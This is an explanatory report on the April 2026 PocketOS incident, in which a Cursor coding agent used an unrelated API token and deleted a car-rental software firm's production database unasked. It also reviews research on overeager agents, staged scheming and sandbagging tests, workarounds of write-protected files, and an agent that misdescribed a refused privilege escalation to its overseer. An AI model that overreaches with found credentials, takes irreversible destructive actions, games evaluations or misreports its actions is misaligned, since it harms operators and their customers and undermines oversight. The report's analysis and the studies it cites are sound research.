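# Who was to blame for the PocketOS database deletion? The debate over a "rogue" AI agent and missing guardrails

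## What happened at PocketOS in April 2026?

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes software for running car rental businesses. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The data was back two days later, but by then the founder's account of the loss had reached millions of people, who were arguing over whether to blame the AI, the companies that sold it, the company that stored the data, or the founder.

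Four companies were involved. PocketOS, run by its founder Jer Crane, handles reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking for its clients. Anysphere, an American company, makes the programming tool Cursor, according to the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 4.6, the AI model that Cursor was running. Railway, a hosting company, rents out the computers and storage that other companies use to run their software.

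A model like Claude only produces text. Cursor shows the model a project's files, runs the commands the model writes, and passes back the results so that the model can choose the next step. Together they form a coding agent, a program that uses an AI model to read files, write code and run commands to carry out a task. The operator, in this case PocketOS, is the person or company that sets the agent to work and gives it access.

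### From a staging task to a deleted volume

Most of what is known about the agent's steps comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post that Crane published on X the day after the deletion. He wrote that the agent was working on a routine task in staging. Software companies usually keep at least two versions of their system: production, the live version customers use, and staging, a separate copy for testing changes, where a mistake should do no harm.

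While working in the staging environment, the agent hit a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one the system expected. Crane did not say which credential it was or what task the agent was doing. The agent could have stopped and reported the problem, but it tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage unit at a hosting company that holds a database's files.

To do that, the agent needed access to Railway. People usually manage Railway storage through a dashboard, while programs use an API, an interface built for software. To use the API, a program must send an API token, a secret string that works for whoever holds it. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but its scope, meaning the actions and systems a token permits, was far wider and included deleting volumes.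 Crane wrote that he had not known this.

The agent then ran a single command using curl, a common program for sending requests over the internet. The command sent Railway's API the token and a "volumeDelete" order with the ID of one volume. It did not contain the word "production" or "staging". Railway's API accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume, which held PocketOS's production database. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but this delayed deletion, also called soft delete, did not yet cover the part of the API that the agent used.

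Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. The figure appeared in nearly every headline, though he did not say how he had measured it, and it seems to cover only the API call, not the agent's earlier search for a token. The volume's backups appeared to be gone too, because Railway, as Crane understood its documentation, stored them in the volume itself.

The agent had rules against behaving like this. PocketOS had written project rules for it, including a blunt warning never to guess, and Cursor adds its own rules in a system prompt, which is standing text sent to the model with the user's requests. These rules are instructions, which the model may fail to follow. An enforced control is a limit built into software or permissions, such as a token that cannot delete anything, and it holds regardless of the model's output. People arguing about PocketOS have used the word "guardrail" for both,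 so a complaint that the guardrails failed can mean either that the model didn't follow an instruction or that no enforced control was there to stop it.

### A Saturday without bookings

The next morning, Crane wrote, people came to pick up cars from rental firms that used PocketOS, and the firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup he could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it and got the system running again, but every reservation and new customer from those three months was missing.

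Firms that had joined PocketOS in that period no longer had accounts in the restored database, but Stripe, PocketOS's payment processor, kept billing them. Crane spent the Saturday helping clients reconstruct their bookings from Stripe's payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails. He expected the billing problems alone to take weeks to fix, but he wrote that before the data came back, so his estimate can't be used to measure the actual damage.

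It is not known how many firms were affected, how many bookings went missing or how much money anyone lost. Crane gave no totals, and ABC News, Live Science and ACS quoted no rental firm in their coverage. There is little reason to doubt that the harm was real, since a booking system missing three months of records will fail customers at the rental counter.

Several outlets also described an outage of 30 hours or more. Crane's "30+ hours" was the time from the deletion to when he was writing, late on Saturday. By then his clients were working again, on old data. The database was therefore unusable for less than 30 hours, though Crane did not say how much less. PocketOS was without complete data for longer, from Friday afternoon to Sunday evening.

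### The recovery

On Sunday 26 April, Crane announced on X that he had been in touch with Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, includes statements from both men. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces one of Crane's posts about the recovery with the date 27 April. The dates probably differ because Crane posted on Sunday evening in the United States, when it was already Monday in Europe.

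Crane alerted Cooper and a colleague publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion on Friday, but more than a day later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, and Crane gave the same figure. They did not connect until Sunday, so PocketOS waited about two days in total for the restoration.

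Railway gave its own account on Tuesday 28 April in a company blog post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data". He said the backups had only looked unavailable, and that Railway keeps a further set at another site in case of disaster. He did not explain the two-day wait, or how PocketOS would merge the recovered database with the bookings it had spent the weekend rebuilding by hand. PocketOS may therefore have had some work left to do even after a full recovery.

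### How the story spread, and two errors that spread with it

Published view counts for Crane's post differ, mainly because they date from different times. ServiceNow, a business software company that sells a product for controlling AI agents, reported 4.5 million views in the first 48 hours in *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. Leib reported more than 6.8 million on 29 April. Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds* gave 6.5 million a day later, presumably from an older count. ServiceNow also claims a combined total of more than 50 million views across X, ABC News, Fast Company and The Register, but it doesn't explain how it reached that total, so it is better not to rely on it.

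The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026, but some of the coverage has the wrong date. Crane, posting on the Saturday, wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and later in the same post called it a Friday afternoon. Live Science, in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, also gives 24 April, as does *Incident 1469* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. ChatAI, in *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), placed the deletion on "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Leib called Sunday the day after the incident, which also implies Saturday. The mistake probably came from treating the date of Crane's post as the date of the event.

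The other error matters more because it overstates the damage. Crane's post described permanent loss, which was accurate when he wrote it, but many people kept repeating the claim after Sunday evening. Notebookcheck's article, published on 30 April and updated on 3 May, still described months of customer records as gone. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists "significant data loss". TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* mentioned a restoration but credited it to the three-month-old backup, confusing Saturday's stopgap with Sunday's recovery.

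The loss was still being described as permanent on 5 May, nine days after the recovery, when ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, told the story to 25,000 people at a conference in Las Vegas. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, covered the speech for Fortune and described the records and backups as "Gone". He also called the company "Rabbit OS", an error that may have been McDermott's or his own.

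| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 24 April | The agent deletes the production volume in the afternoon. Crane alerts Railway on X within ten minutes. | Crane |
| Sat 25 April | Rental firms open without recent bookings. PocketOS falls back on a three-month-old backup. Crane publishes his post. | Crane |
| Sun 26 April | Railway restores the data, and Crane announces it. | Leib |
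| Mon 27 April | Cooper writes on X that Railway has been working on a product named Guardrails. | Leib |
| Tue 28 April | Railway publishes its account and reports that API deletions now have the 48-hour delay. Crane tells ABC News that he is still "extremely bullish on AI". | Abdelwahab; Leib |
| Wed 29 April | Cooper confirms the recovery in a statement to ABC News. | Leib |
| Tue 5 May | McDermott retells the story in Las Vegas. | Lichtenberg |
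| May, day not given | ServiceNow publishes an interview in which Crane shares his screen. | ServiceNow |

### Whose word the account rests on

Some early readers doubted that PocketOS existed. One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, could find no trace of the company and suspected a hoax. Others soon found its website, which had news items going back to 2021, and its earlier name, Pocket RentalOS. Railway settled the question by acknowledging that PocketOS was a customer and that the deletion had happened.

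Railway has confirmed the last part of the sequence. Abdelwahab wrote that the agent found a token stored on the user's machine and used it to call "volumeDelete" on a production volume, that the token gave access to everything in the account, and that the API deleted the volume immediately. This is good evidence because Railway could check each of these facts, except perhaps where the token was stored, and because two of them, the token's broad access and the immediate deletion, reflect badly on the company.

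Railway presumably could not see what happened inside Cursor, on PocketOS's side, before the API call, so the account of the routine task, the credential mismatch and the search through unrelated files depends on Crane's word. Abdelwahab wrote that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but he may have been relying on Crane's post. Crane is also the source for the harm to the rental firms and the age of the backup. Anysphere and Anthropic might have records that could confirm or correct the early steps, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery.

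Crane had asked the agent to explain itself, and part of what he knew may have come from its answer. For that reason The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”*, advised taking the details "with a grain of salt". It remains unclear how an agent working in staging came to delete production data. According to the explanation Crane published, the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and did not check whether staging and production shared the volume. Crane did not say whether they did. ServiceNow later wrote that PocketOS had no infrastructure-level separation between staging and production, which is consistent with a shared volume but does not establish that there was one.

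It is also unclear whether the agent was in Plan Mode, which Cursor markets as limiting the agent to reading and planning until the user approves. A Hacker News commenter claimed that Crane had written on X that it was, and thought Crane was lying. In his long post, Crane mentioned Plan Mode when criticising Cursor's marketing and its past failures, but he did not say that the agent was using it that Friday.

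The session log, which records what the model wrote and which commands it ran, could resolve most of these questions. During the filmed interview with ServiceNow, Crane opened the log, the project rules, the file that had held the token and the deletion event in his Railway dashboard. *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, a post on ServiceNow's user forum, describes him walking through "the actual Cursor session log". This is better evidence than his word alone, since he would have had to forge several documents to mislead the interviewer. But ServiceNow was using the incident to advertise its product, and viewers could see only the parts of the log that Crane scrolled to. No full text of the log is known to be public.

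## Did the agent go rogue?

Much of the press called the agent "rogue" from the start. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) used the word in its full headline and called the agent "deranged" further down. Computing also used it in the headline *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The Guardian wrote of an agent "gone rogue", and ABC News put the word in quotation marks. The Blaze's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data* (2026) went further, treating the deletion as defiance.

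In *The machines are rising*, an article for the South African newspaper Cape Argus, Sherman compared the agent's explanation to a line from *The Terminator*. PocketOS was using Cursor to work on its software, not to book cars for customers, as Sherman wrote.

Crane never uses the word "rogue" in his long post. He wrote that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative" and called its explanation a confession, and both phrases suggest a rogue agent. But he also wrote that this was not a story about "one bad agent or one bad API". Treating the deletion as a freak act by a single agent would have weakened his case against the companies that sold him the tools.

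Railway had the opposite interest. Its chief executive, Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI", a phrase that attributes the deletion to a misbehaving AI that belonged to the customer, not to Railway. Within days, Railway also admitted faults of its own, so the phrase was not its whole defence. ServiceNow, which sells agent controls and benefits when customers fear agents, used "rogue" in the title of its own article. The word could still be accurate even if it served these companies' interests.

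### Mistake, overreach or defiance

People call machines "rogue" when they malfunction and when they turn on their owners. A later Tom's Hardware headline, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, even uses the word alongside "accidentally". People who call the PocketOS agent "rogue" could be making any of three claims, more than one of which may be true.

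| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The agent acted on a false assumption about what its command would do. | Signs that the model treated the production volume as something else |
| Overreach | The agent did something its operator had not authorised, in the course of the operator's task. | The request the operator made, and a record of what the agent did |
| Defiance | The agent knowingly broke an instruction, or pursued an aim of its own. | An instruction that covered the action, with text from before the deletion in which the model recognised it; or conduct that makes no sense as part of the task |

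Anthropic had drawn almost the same distinctions before the deletion. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safety feature of the company's own coding agent, lists the reasons an agent might do something dangerous. In "overeager behavior", Anthropic's name for overreach, the agent understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve. In an "honest mistake", the agent misjudges how far the effects of an action will spread, for example by assuming a shared resource is only for testing. A misaligned model typically pursues a goal of its own, but Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. The list also includes prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, but nothing in Crane's account suggests this happened.

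Anthropic makes the model, so it has an interest in classifying failures as overeagerness rather than misalignment. But the categories predate the PocketOS deletion. A summary of the post on the website gu-log (2026) is dated 26 March, about four weeks earlier.

### An unrequested deletion with a found token

Overreach is the easiest of these claims to establish. Crane wrote that nobody had asked for a deletion, and Railway's account matches his. The agent also used a token meant for managing web domains. Anthropic's two examples of overeager behaviour are using a credential an agent happened to find and deleting something it "judged to be in the way". The PocketOS agent did the first and, as far as anyone can tell, the second.

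Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, which began much as the PocketOS deletion did, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and searched configuration files for other API tokens without asking permission. In another, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent deleted branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies. In a third, an agent attempted to restructure a production database.

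Crane's post does not include the request he gave the agent, so the evidence is incomplete. Developers sometimes wipe and rebuild a staging database, and a broad request to get staging working might cover that. Such a request less plausibly covers using a token from an unrelated file. However, Crane did not say whether the file labelled the token, so the agent may have had no way of knowing what it was for. The use was unauthorised in that no person had approved it, but the token technically permitted the deletion.

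The evidence for a mistake is mainly the agent's own statement that it had guessed about staging. A model's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of what caused it, but the circumstances also suggest a mistake. The agent was working in staging, and deleting the production database would not have helped with that work. The command identified the volume only by an ID, which made a mix-up easy. However, the model may never have considered which environment the volume served, in which case "careless" would describe the deletion better than "mistaken".

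The agent overreached by deleting a volume at all, and its mistaken guess meant that the deletion affected the rental firms. If the guess had been right, the agent would still have deleted a volume without being asked, using a token meant for something else. PocketOS would probably have lost some test data, and few people outside the company would have heard about it.

### What the broken rules covered

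The agent can only have disobeyed if it had been given an order. Tom's Hardware inferred from the explanation that the agent "knew" it was in the wrong. Computing wrote that, despite multiple safeguards, Cursor "simply opted to ignore them". Both publications relied on two rules, one from Cursor and one from PocketOS, that the agent quoted after the deletion.

As the agent quoted it, Cursor's rule banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as forced pushes and hard resets. Git is a program developers use to track versions of their code. A forced push can overwrite the history a team shares, and a hard reset throws away changes that nobody has saved to that history. Deleting a volume through a hosting company's API is not a git command, so the rule as quoted did not cover it.

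In its explanation, the agent extended the ban on forced pushes to deleting a volume, which it called "far worse than a force push". A sensible employee would do the same and would not take the ban as permission to delete a database. But an agent that fails to extend a rule to a case the rule does not mention has shown poor judgement rather than disobedience.

Later in his post, Crane shortened the rule to "don't run destructive operations". This version left out the word "git", so it would have covered the deletion, and readers who remembered it had reason to think the agent had broken a direct ban. Crane wrote that the rules in the agent's explanation were consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and his own project rules, but he gave their wording only as the agent had quoted it.

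If the agent guessed, it broke PocketOS's own rule, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" But it may have done so by mistake rather than in defiance. To follow the rule, a model has to recognize that it is guessing, and a wrong assumption often goes unnoticed until something breaks.

The agent's most quoted sentence, "I violated every principle I was given", introduced a list of four failings. The PocketOS rule covers guessing, and the Cursor rule, read generously, covers running a destructive action unasked. Crane's post includes no rule about the other two, acting without understanding and not reading Railway's documentation. PocketOS's project rules may contain a prohibition that fits better, but Crane did not cite one.

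Crane mentioned an earlier complaint that comes closer to disobedience. In December 2025, a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. But a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits, so the software around the model may have been partly at fault.

An agent with something like an aim of its own would leave different evidence. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, to pressure him into reversing his rejection of its proposed code. Crane's account of PocketOS includes nothing comparable. There, the agent deleted the database in a bad attempt to get past an obstacle in its task, and when Crane asked about the deletion, it listed what it had done.

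### The Blaze's "defiance rate"

The Blaze presented the deletion as part of a trend. It wrote that most AI agents have a "defiance rate of less than 1%", but that the problem "seems to be getting worse". Its evidence for the trend was the PocketOS deletion and one earlier incident, in which Claude Code deleted data belonging to DataTalks.Club, an online community for machine learning engineers.

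The figure of less than 1% comes from The Blaze's *AI models are reprogramming themselves to 'play dumb'*, a report from the previous year on a study by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers gave models a goal and told them to pursue it strongly. In several of the tests, the models then learned that the company wanted something else or planned to replace them. The researchers checked whether the models would try to disable monitoring or copy themselves to another server. They also tested whether models would deliberately do badly in an exam if a good score would lead the company to reduce their abilities.

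The Blaze's 2026 article quoted Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, reasoning in these tests that it was best to be "vague" about what it had done. The tests show that models could scheme when researchers placed them in a conflict, but they do not measure how often coding agents disobey people in ordinary work. No one had threatened the PocketOS agent with replacement or given it a goal that clashed with its operator's.

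The percentages reported by The Blaze look wrong. It said models undermined oversight in 0.02% to 0.05% of cases, but at 0.02%, researchers would need about 5,000 runs to expect a single case. More likely, The Blaze added a percent sign to fractions of 0.02 to 0.05. The rates would then be 2% to 5%, a hundred times higher, though still for staged conflicts.

### How often coding agents exceed their task

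Research on overreach is closer to the PocketOS case. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 coding sessions that developers had made public, more than 3,200 of them in Cursor. Using an AI model, they identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. The agent went beyond the request in 10.2% of these episodes and broke an explicit constraint in 38.3%, with some episodes counting as both.

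The researchers found only 11 episodes (0.07%) with damage that was hard to reverse, or roughly one for every 1,900 sessions. In five of the 11, the damage reached systems outside the project, as it did at PocketOS. The count is uncertain because the AI model's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time. The sample also contains few private company projects, where an agent is more likely to be near live customer data.

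These sessions offer little support for The Blaze's suggestion of a worsening trend. The rate of such episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The share of these episodes that involved overreach also shrank, although the share that involved broken constraints grew.

Experiments produce higher rates of overreach because researchers build each scenario around an opportunity for it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, count an action as overeager if the user's request did not authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changed something or read something sensitive. In one of their 500 scenarios, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four coding agents they tested deleted the credentials. The paper cites PocketOS as a real case of the same behaviour,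 though it describes the task as a migration, which Crane's post does not mention.

Across about 7,500 runs, the rate of overreach depended more on the coding agent than on the model inside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a sister model of Opus 4.6, overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent designed to ask before continuing. If overreach came from a fixed tendency in the model, the two rates should be much closer. The wording of the request also affected the rate. In a smaller set of paired tests in Claude Code, Sonnet overreached in 3.9% of runs when the request stated what the agent had permission to do, and in 15.8% when Qu and colleagues removed that passage.

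*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found overreach in 19.5% of 10,000 runs on harmless tasks. The system steered its runs towards the scenarios that most often caused overreach and added small nudges in that direction, so the figure should not be read as an everyday rate. OpenHands had the lowest rates in the earlier study, but in *SNARE* it had the highest of any pairing, 57.2% with a model named GLM-5. Comparisons between products evidently depend heavily on test design, and neither study included Cursor.

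The experiment most like the PocketOS incident came in November 2026, in Lim and Neo's *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took real coding sessions and had an AI model continue them by playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's commands. In one scenario, the agent tries to submit code, the system rejects its credential, and a colleague's working credential sits in a nearby file. Three recent models, none of them Claude models, each used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 runs. In some runs the agent never found the credential, so the rate was probably higher in the runs where it did.

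Lim and Neo also tested the effect of a written rule. When a task required changing a write-protected file, the models tried to get round the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. After a project rule forbade this, two of the models stopped completely, but Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still did it in 13 of 100. In one of those runs, the model's reasoning described the rule as a "hard constraint" and then turned to working around it. Similar text from before the PocketOS deletion would be real evidence of defiance, but Crane's post contains only what the agent wrote afterwards.

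### Is "rogue" a fair word for it?

The case for calling the agent "rogue" is stronger if it leaves motive out. PocketOS gave the agent a routine task, and it deleted data nobody had asked it to touch, using a token it had not been given for the job and a command that offered no way to undo the deletion. Railway later recovered the data, but the agent had no reason to expect that. An operator in that position has lost control of a tool, whatever the model's reasoning. Anthropic itself wrote that the defence is to block the action, whether the agent is overeager, mistaken or misaligned. It added that overeager behaviour can be harder to catch because the reasoning behind it contains nothing hostile.

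Whether the agent is called "rogue" matters a good deal for blame but hardly at all for preventing the next deletion. A rogue employee knowingly defies an employer's wishes, and the employer can often disown what follows. The public evidence shows that the PocketOS agent overreached, probably by mistake, but it includes no instruction that plainly forbade the deletion and no sign that the agent had an aim other than its task. The agent also did not bypass any enforced control that Crane described, since Railway's API accepted a valid token and carried out the order. At least one law firm that wrote about the case denied that the AI had gone rogue.

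"Overeager" is more accurate than "rogue", but it is also slanted. The model's maker uses the term, and it makes the loss of a company's database sound like too much helpfulness. "Overreach" is better because it describes what the agent did without implying a motive.

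## What does the agent's "confession" show?

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database and published its reply of about 170 words. The reply opens with PocketOS's rule against guessing, followed by "and that's exactly what I did". The agent then describes its guess about staging, quotes Cursor's rule on git commands, and writes that it "decided to do it on my own" when it should have asked first or found a safer fix. It ends with the list of four failings.

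Crane called this a confession and treated it as testimony, "the agent on the record, in writing". He used it mainly against Cursor, arguing that the agent had explained exactly which safety rules it ignored.

Many journalists followed him. Live Science wrote in its headline that the agent "confesses", but qualified this under the subheading "Confessing without understanding". The headline on Sherman's article called the reply a "chilling admission of guilt". Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) called it an "apology" in its full headline, although the agent never wrote that it was sorry. *AI agents behaving badly*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reported that Cursor "swore" when Crane asked about the deletion, but the agent was quoting a swear word from PocketOS's own rule.

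Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* was more sceptical, despite its headline. It argued that a chatbot "can't actually confess to anything" and found the reply's missing spaces odd, since chatbots usually write clean text. The spaces are missing where paragraphs and list items would begin, so the line breaks were probably lost when Crane pasted the text into his post.

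### Why developers rejected the word

The agent had nothing to lose by confessing, so one of the usual reasons to believe a confession is missing. AI models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, and Live Science cited this as a reason for caution. In its reply, the agent blamed only itself, not whoever had stored a powerful token in a project file. Gizmodo remarked that such a forceful confession would raise the worry that the mistake was really the user's.

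Many developers also doubted that the agent could report its own reasons. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, based on the text so far. When a user asks why it did something, it produces the answer the same way, with the question added to that text. One Hacker News commenter called the agent's answer "plausible text" based on Crane's prompt. Another thought that asking a coding agent for its reasons showed a misunderstanding of how it works.

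*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on how to test models' accounts of themselves, points out that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation after the answer, and nothing guarantees that the explanation draws on whatever caused the answer. The model may build a plausible story from the answer alone, or it may use the real cause, and a reader of the transcript cannot tell which happened. The developers were therefore right that the reply proves little about the agent's reasons, but it could still be true.

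Some commenters on Hacker News defended asking an agent to explain its actions. One said that people invent reasons too, citing Roger Sperry's experiments on patients with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres, and argued that a model's answer can still give clues about what in its prompt triggered the behaviour. Another wrote that models' explanations match independent analysis of the same behaviour "at well above chance", but gave no data.

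### How the question shapes the answer

Crane's post does not give the exact wording of his question, and a model's reply depends on how a question is worded. Goedecke, a software developer, made this point in *Do not yell at the language model* after an earlier case in which an agent made by Replit, another coding company, deleted a production database. The user had pressed the agent about its mistakes and asked it to write an apology letter. Goedecke argued that a model adapts to the tone of a conversation and to its own earlier messages, so a user who keeps demanding admissions of fault will get more of them, and perhaps more mistakes as well.

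*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that gave two very different accounts of the same incident. The agent had installed software without authorisation and tried to gain administrator privileges, which the system refused. It told a second agent overseeing it, unprompted, that the process had failed because "a necessary dependency is not installed". In a later structured debrief, it described the same events as something much closer to a breach of policy.

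The paper recommends structured questions because an agent's unprompted report may repeat the thinking that caused the problem. That is reasonable, but it also means the questioner helps decide whether an agent describes a technical fault or an offence. This was a single incident, and the audience changed along with the question, so it doesn't show how much the wording alone mattered. If Crane had asked only for a status report, the PocketOS agent might have written about a credential problem it had not yet solved.

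### Did Crane ask in the same session?

The reply would have been much weaker evidence if it had come from a new session. The agent would still have received the project rules and Cursor's system prompt, but its only information about the deletion would have come from Crane or the project's files. Its statement that it had "guessed" would then have been speculation about another run of the same model.

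In the original session, the model would have had access to the earlier commands and their results. It might also have had access to its own reasoning, since many models write out their reasoning before they act. A Hacker News commenter noted that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex hide this text from users but keep it available to the agent for the rest of the session. It is not known whether Cursor did the same at PocketOS.

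Sean Regan, who interviewed Crane for ServiceNow, asked him whether the agent's reply came from the same active session or a fresh one. ServiceNow's article prints the question but links to a video for Crane's answer. Crane's post suggests it was the same session, since he wrote that he asked "the agent" why it did it and that "it wrote back". The reply also mentions the credential mismatch and that nobody had requested a deletion, though Crane could have supplied both details in his question. If he asked in the same session, his question should appear in the session log soon after the deletion.

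A model has only patchy access to its earlier reasons, even in the same session. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and replaced the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say that word, the models usually called it an accident.

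Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" while the model was processing the original sentence. The model now accepted the word as its own more often. Adding the pattern after the forced answer had no similar effect. The model was therefore drawing on its internal state from before the answer, not just on the text of the conversation.

This counts against the view that a model can only invent its reasons afterwards. But when the models accepted the planted word, they also made up explanations for why it had appeared. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named a planted concept only about 20% of the time, and Lindsey wrote that "failures of introspection remain the norm". The study predates Opus 4.6, and recognising a single word is much simpler than explaining a chain of decisions that led to a deletion.

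### How well models explain themselves

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors.

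The researchers also replaced the models' explanations with ones from other companies' models that had given the same answer. For the Claude 4.5 models, the substitutes removed 28.0% of the errors, while the models' own explanations removed 30.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasoning that another capable model could have supplied, and a small part came from self-knowledge. About 6% of the explanations by Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier version of the model used at PocketOS, misled all the predicting models.

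These results give some support to the commenter who thought explanations did better than chance. But Mayne and colleagues used short yes-or-no questions, and nobody had just told the models that they had caused a disaster. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) comes closer to Crane's situation on the second point. Six models had to match written answers to the ages of the people who wrote them. In 603 sessions, the researchers then revealed the correct matches and asked the models to explain their reasoning.

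The model with the most self-critical explanations began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user and used "stereotype" or a related word in 68. The bias also affected its judgements more than those of any other model. A model can therefore describe an error fluently after someone points it out and still have judged badly beforehand, though this one may well have described its bias correctly.

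ServiceNow missed this difference when it wrote that the PocketOS model "understood the rules and could articulate exactly what it did wrong". Being able to state a rule after the deletion is not evidence that the rule influenced the decision to delete. The same article later warns that an agent's explanation may have "no causal relationship to what actually happened".

### Which parts of the reply can be checked

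The reply mixes claims about rules and actions, which leave records, with claims about what the agent was thinking, which may not.

| Claim in the reply | What could confirm it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS had a rule against guessing | The project rules file | Crane showed the file on camera |
| Cursor had a rule on destructive git commands | Cursor's system prompt | Crane wrote that the rules matched Cursor's documented language and his own project rules |
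| The agent deleted a volume through the API | Railway's records | Crane published the command, and Railway confirmed the deletion |
| Nobody asked for the deletion | The original request | Crane's word; his post leaves out the request, though the log he showed on camera may include it |
| The agent did not read Railway's documentation or check the volume ID | The session log | The reply, and the parts of the log that Crane showed on camera |
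| The agent "guessed" that only staging would be affected | Reasoning written before the deletion, if the log contains any | The reply, circumstances that fit it, and any reasoning visible in the filmed parts of the log |
| The agent "decided" to fix the mismatch this way | The log for the order of events; the motive is harder to establish | For the order, Crane's account and the filmed parts of the log; for the motive, mainly the reply |

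The rules file may have contained rules that the agent did not quote in its reply. According to ServiceNow, the file included "a direct prohibition on running destructive commands without user request". If that is accurate, the agent broke a rule that plainly covered the deletion, whereas neither of the two rules it quoted clearly did. But ServiceNow did not give the rule's wording, and it may have been paraphrasing the rule about git commands.

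The claim that the agent "guessed" is weaker than it looks, because PocketOS's rule, which was in the model's context, already used the word "guess". A model explaining the deletion with that rule in its context could easily write that it had guessed, whether or not it had.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a way to test such a claim, in which researchers edit a model's prompt and measure whether its behaviour changes. In one example, a model misdescribed the output of a random-number function about 87% of the time. The researchers accepted a proposed cause only if an edit targeting it changed that rate.

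Someone with the full PocketOS log could run a similar test by restarting the agent just before the deletion, connecting it to a harmless imitation of Railway's API, and running it many times, with and without a note that staging and production shared the volume. If the agent deleted the volume much less often with the note, the lack of that information had probably mattered. If the note made no difference, the supposed guess was probably not the cause. The test would not show whether the agent guessed wrong about the link to production or never considered it. A Hacker News commenter suggested provoking bad behaviour in a fake environment, fixing whatever the model gives as the cause, and checking whether the behaviour becomes rarer.

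Crane can support his complaint about Cursor without the agent's reply, because the rules file and the API command are enough to establish that written instructions did not prevent the deletion. He needs the reply only for the stronger claim that the agent knew the rules applied and ignored them. Reasoning the model wrote before the deletion would be better evidence for that claim. Crane showed the session log on camera, but neither his post nor ServiceNow's article quotes any such reasoning from it.

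## Whom did PocketOS's founder blame, and on what grounds?

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway by name. He also blamed the wider industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making them safe. Near the end of his post, he called the event "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". The backups were Railway's, so the third charge was also against Railway. He did not accuse Anthropic, whose model wrote the command, but promised a separate article on the model's responsibility.

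He accused Cursor of advertising protection it did not deliver. He quoted its documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering or destroying production systems, and its advice that a human should approve privileged operations. By his account, PocketOS instead got a rule in a prompt, which the model failed to follow.

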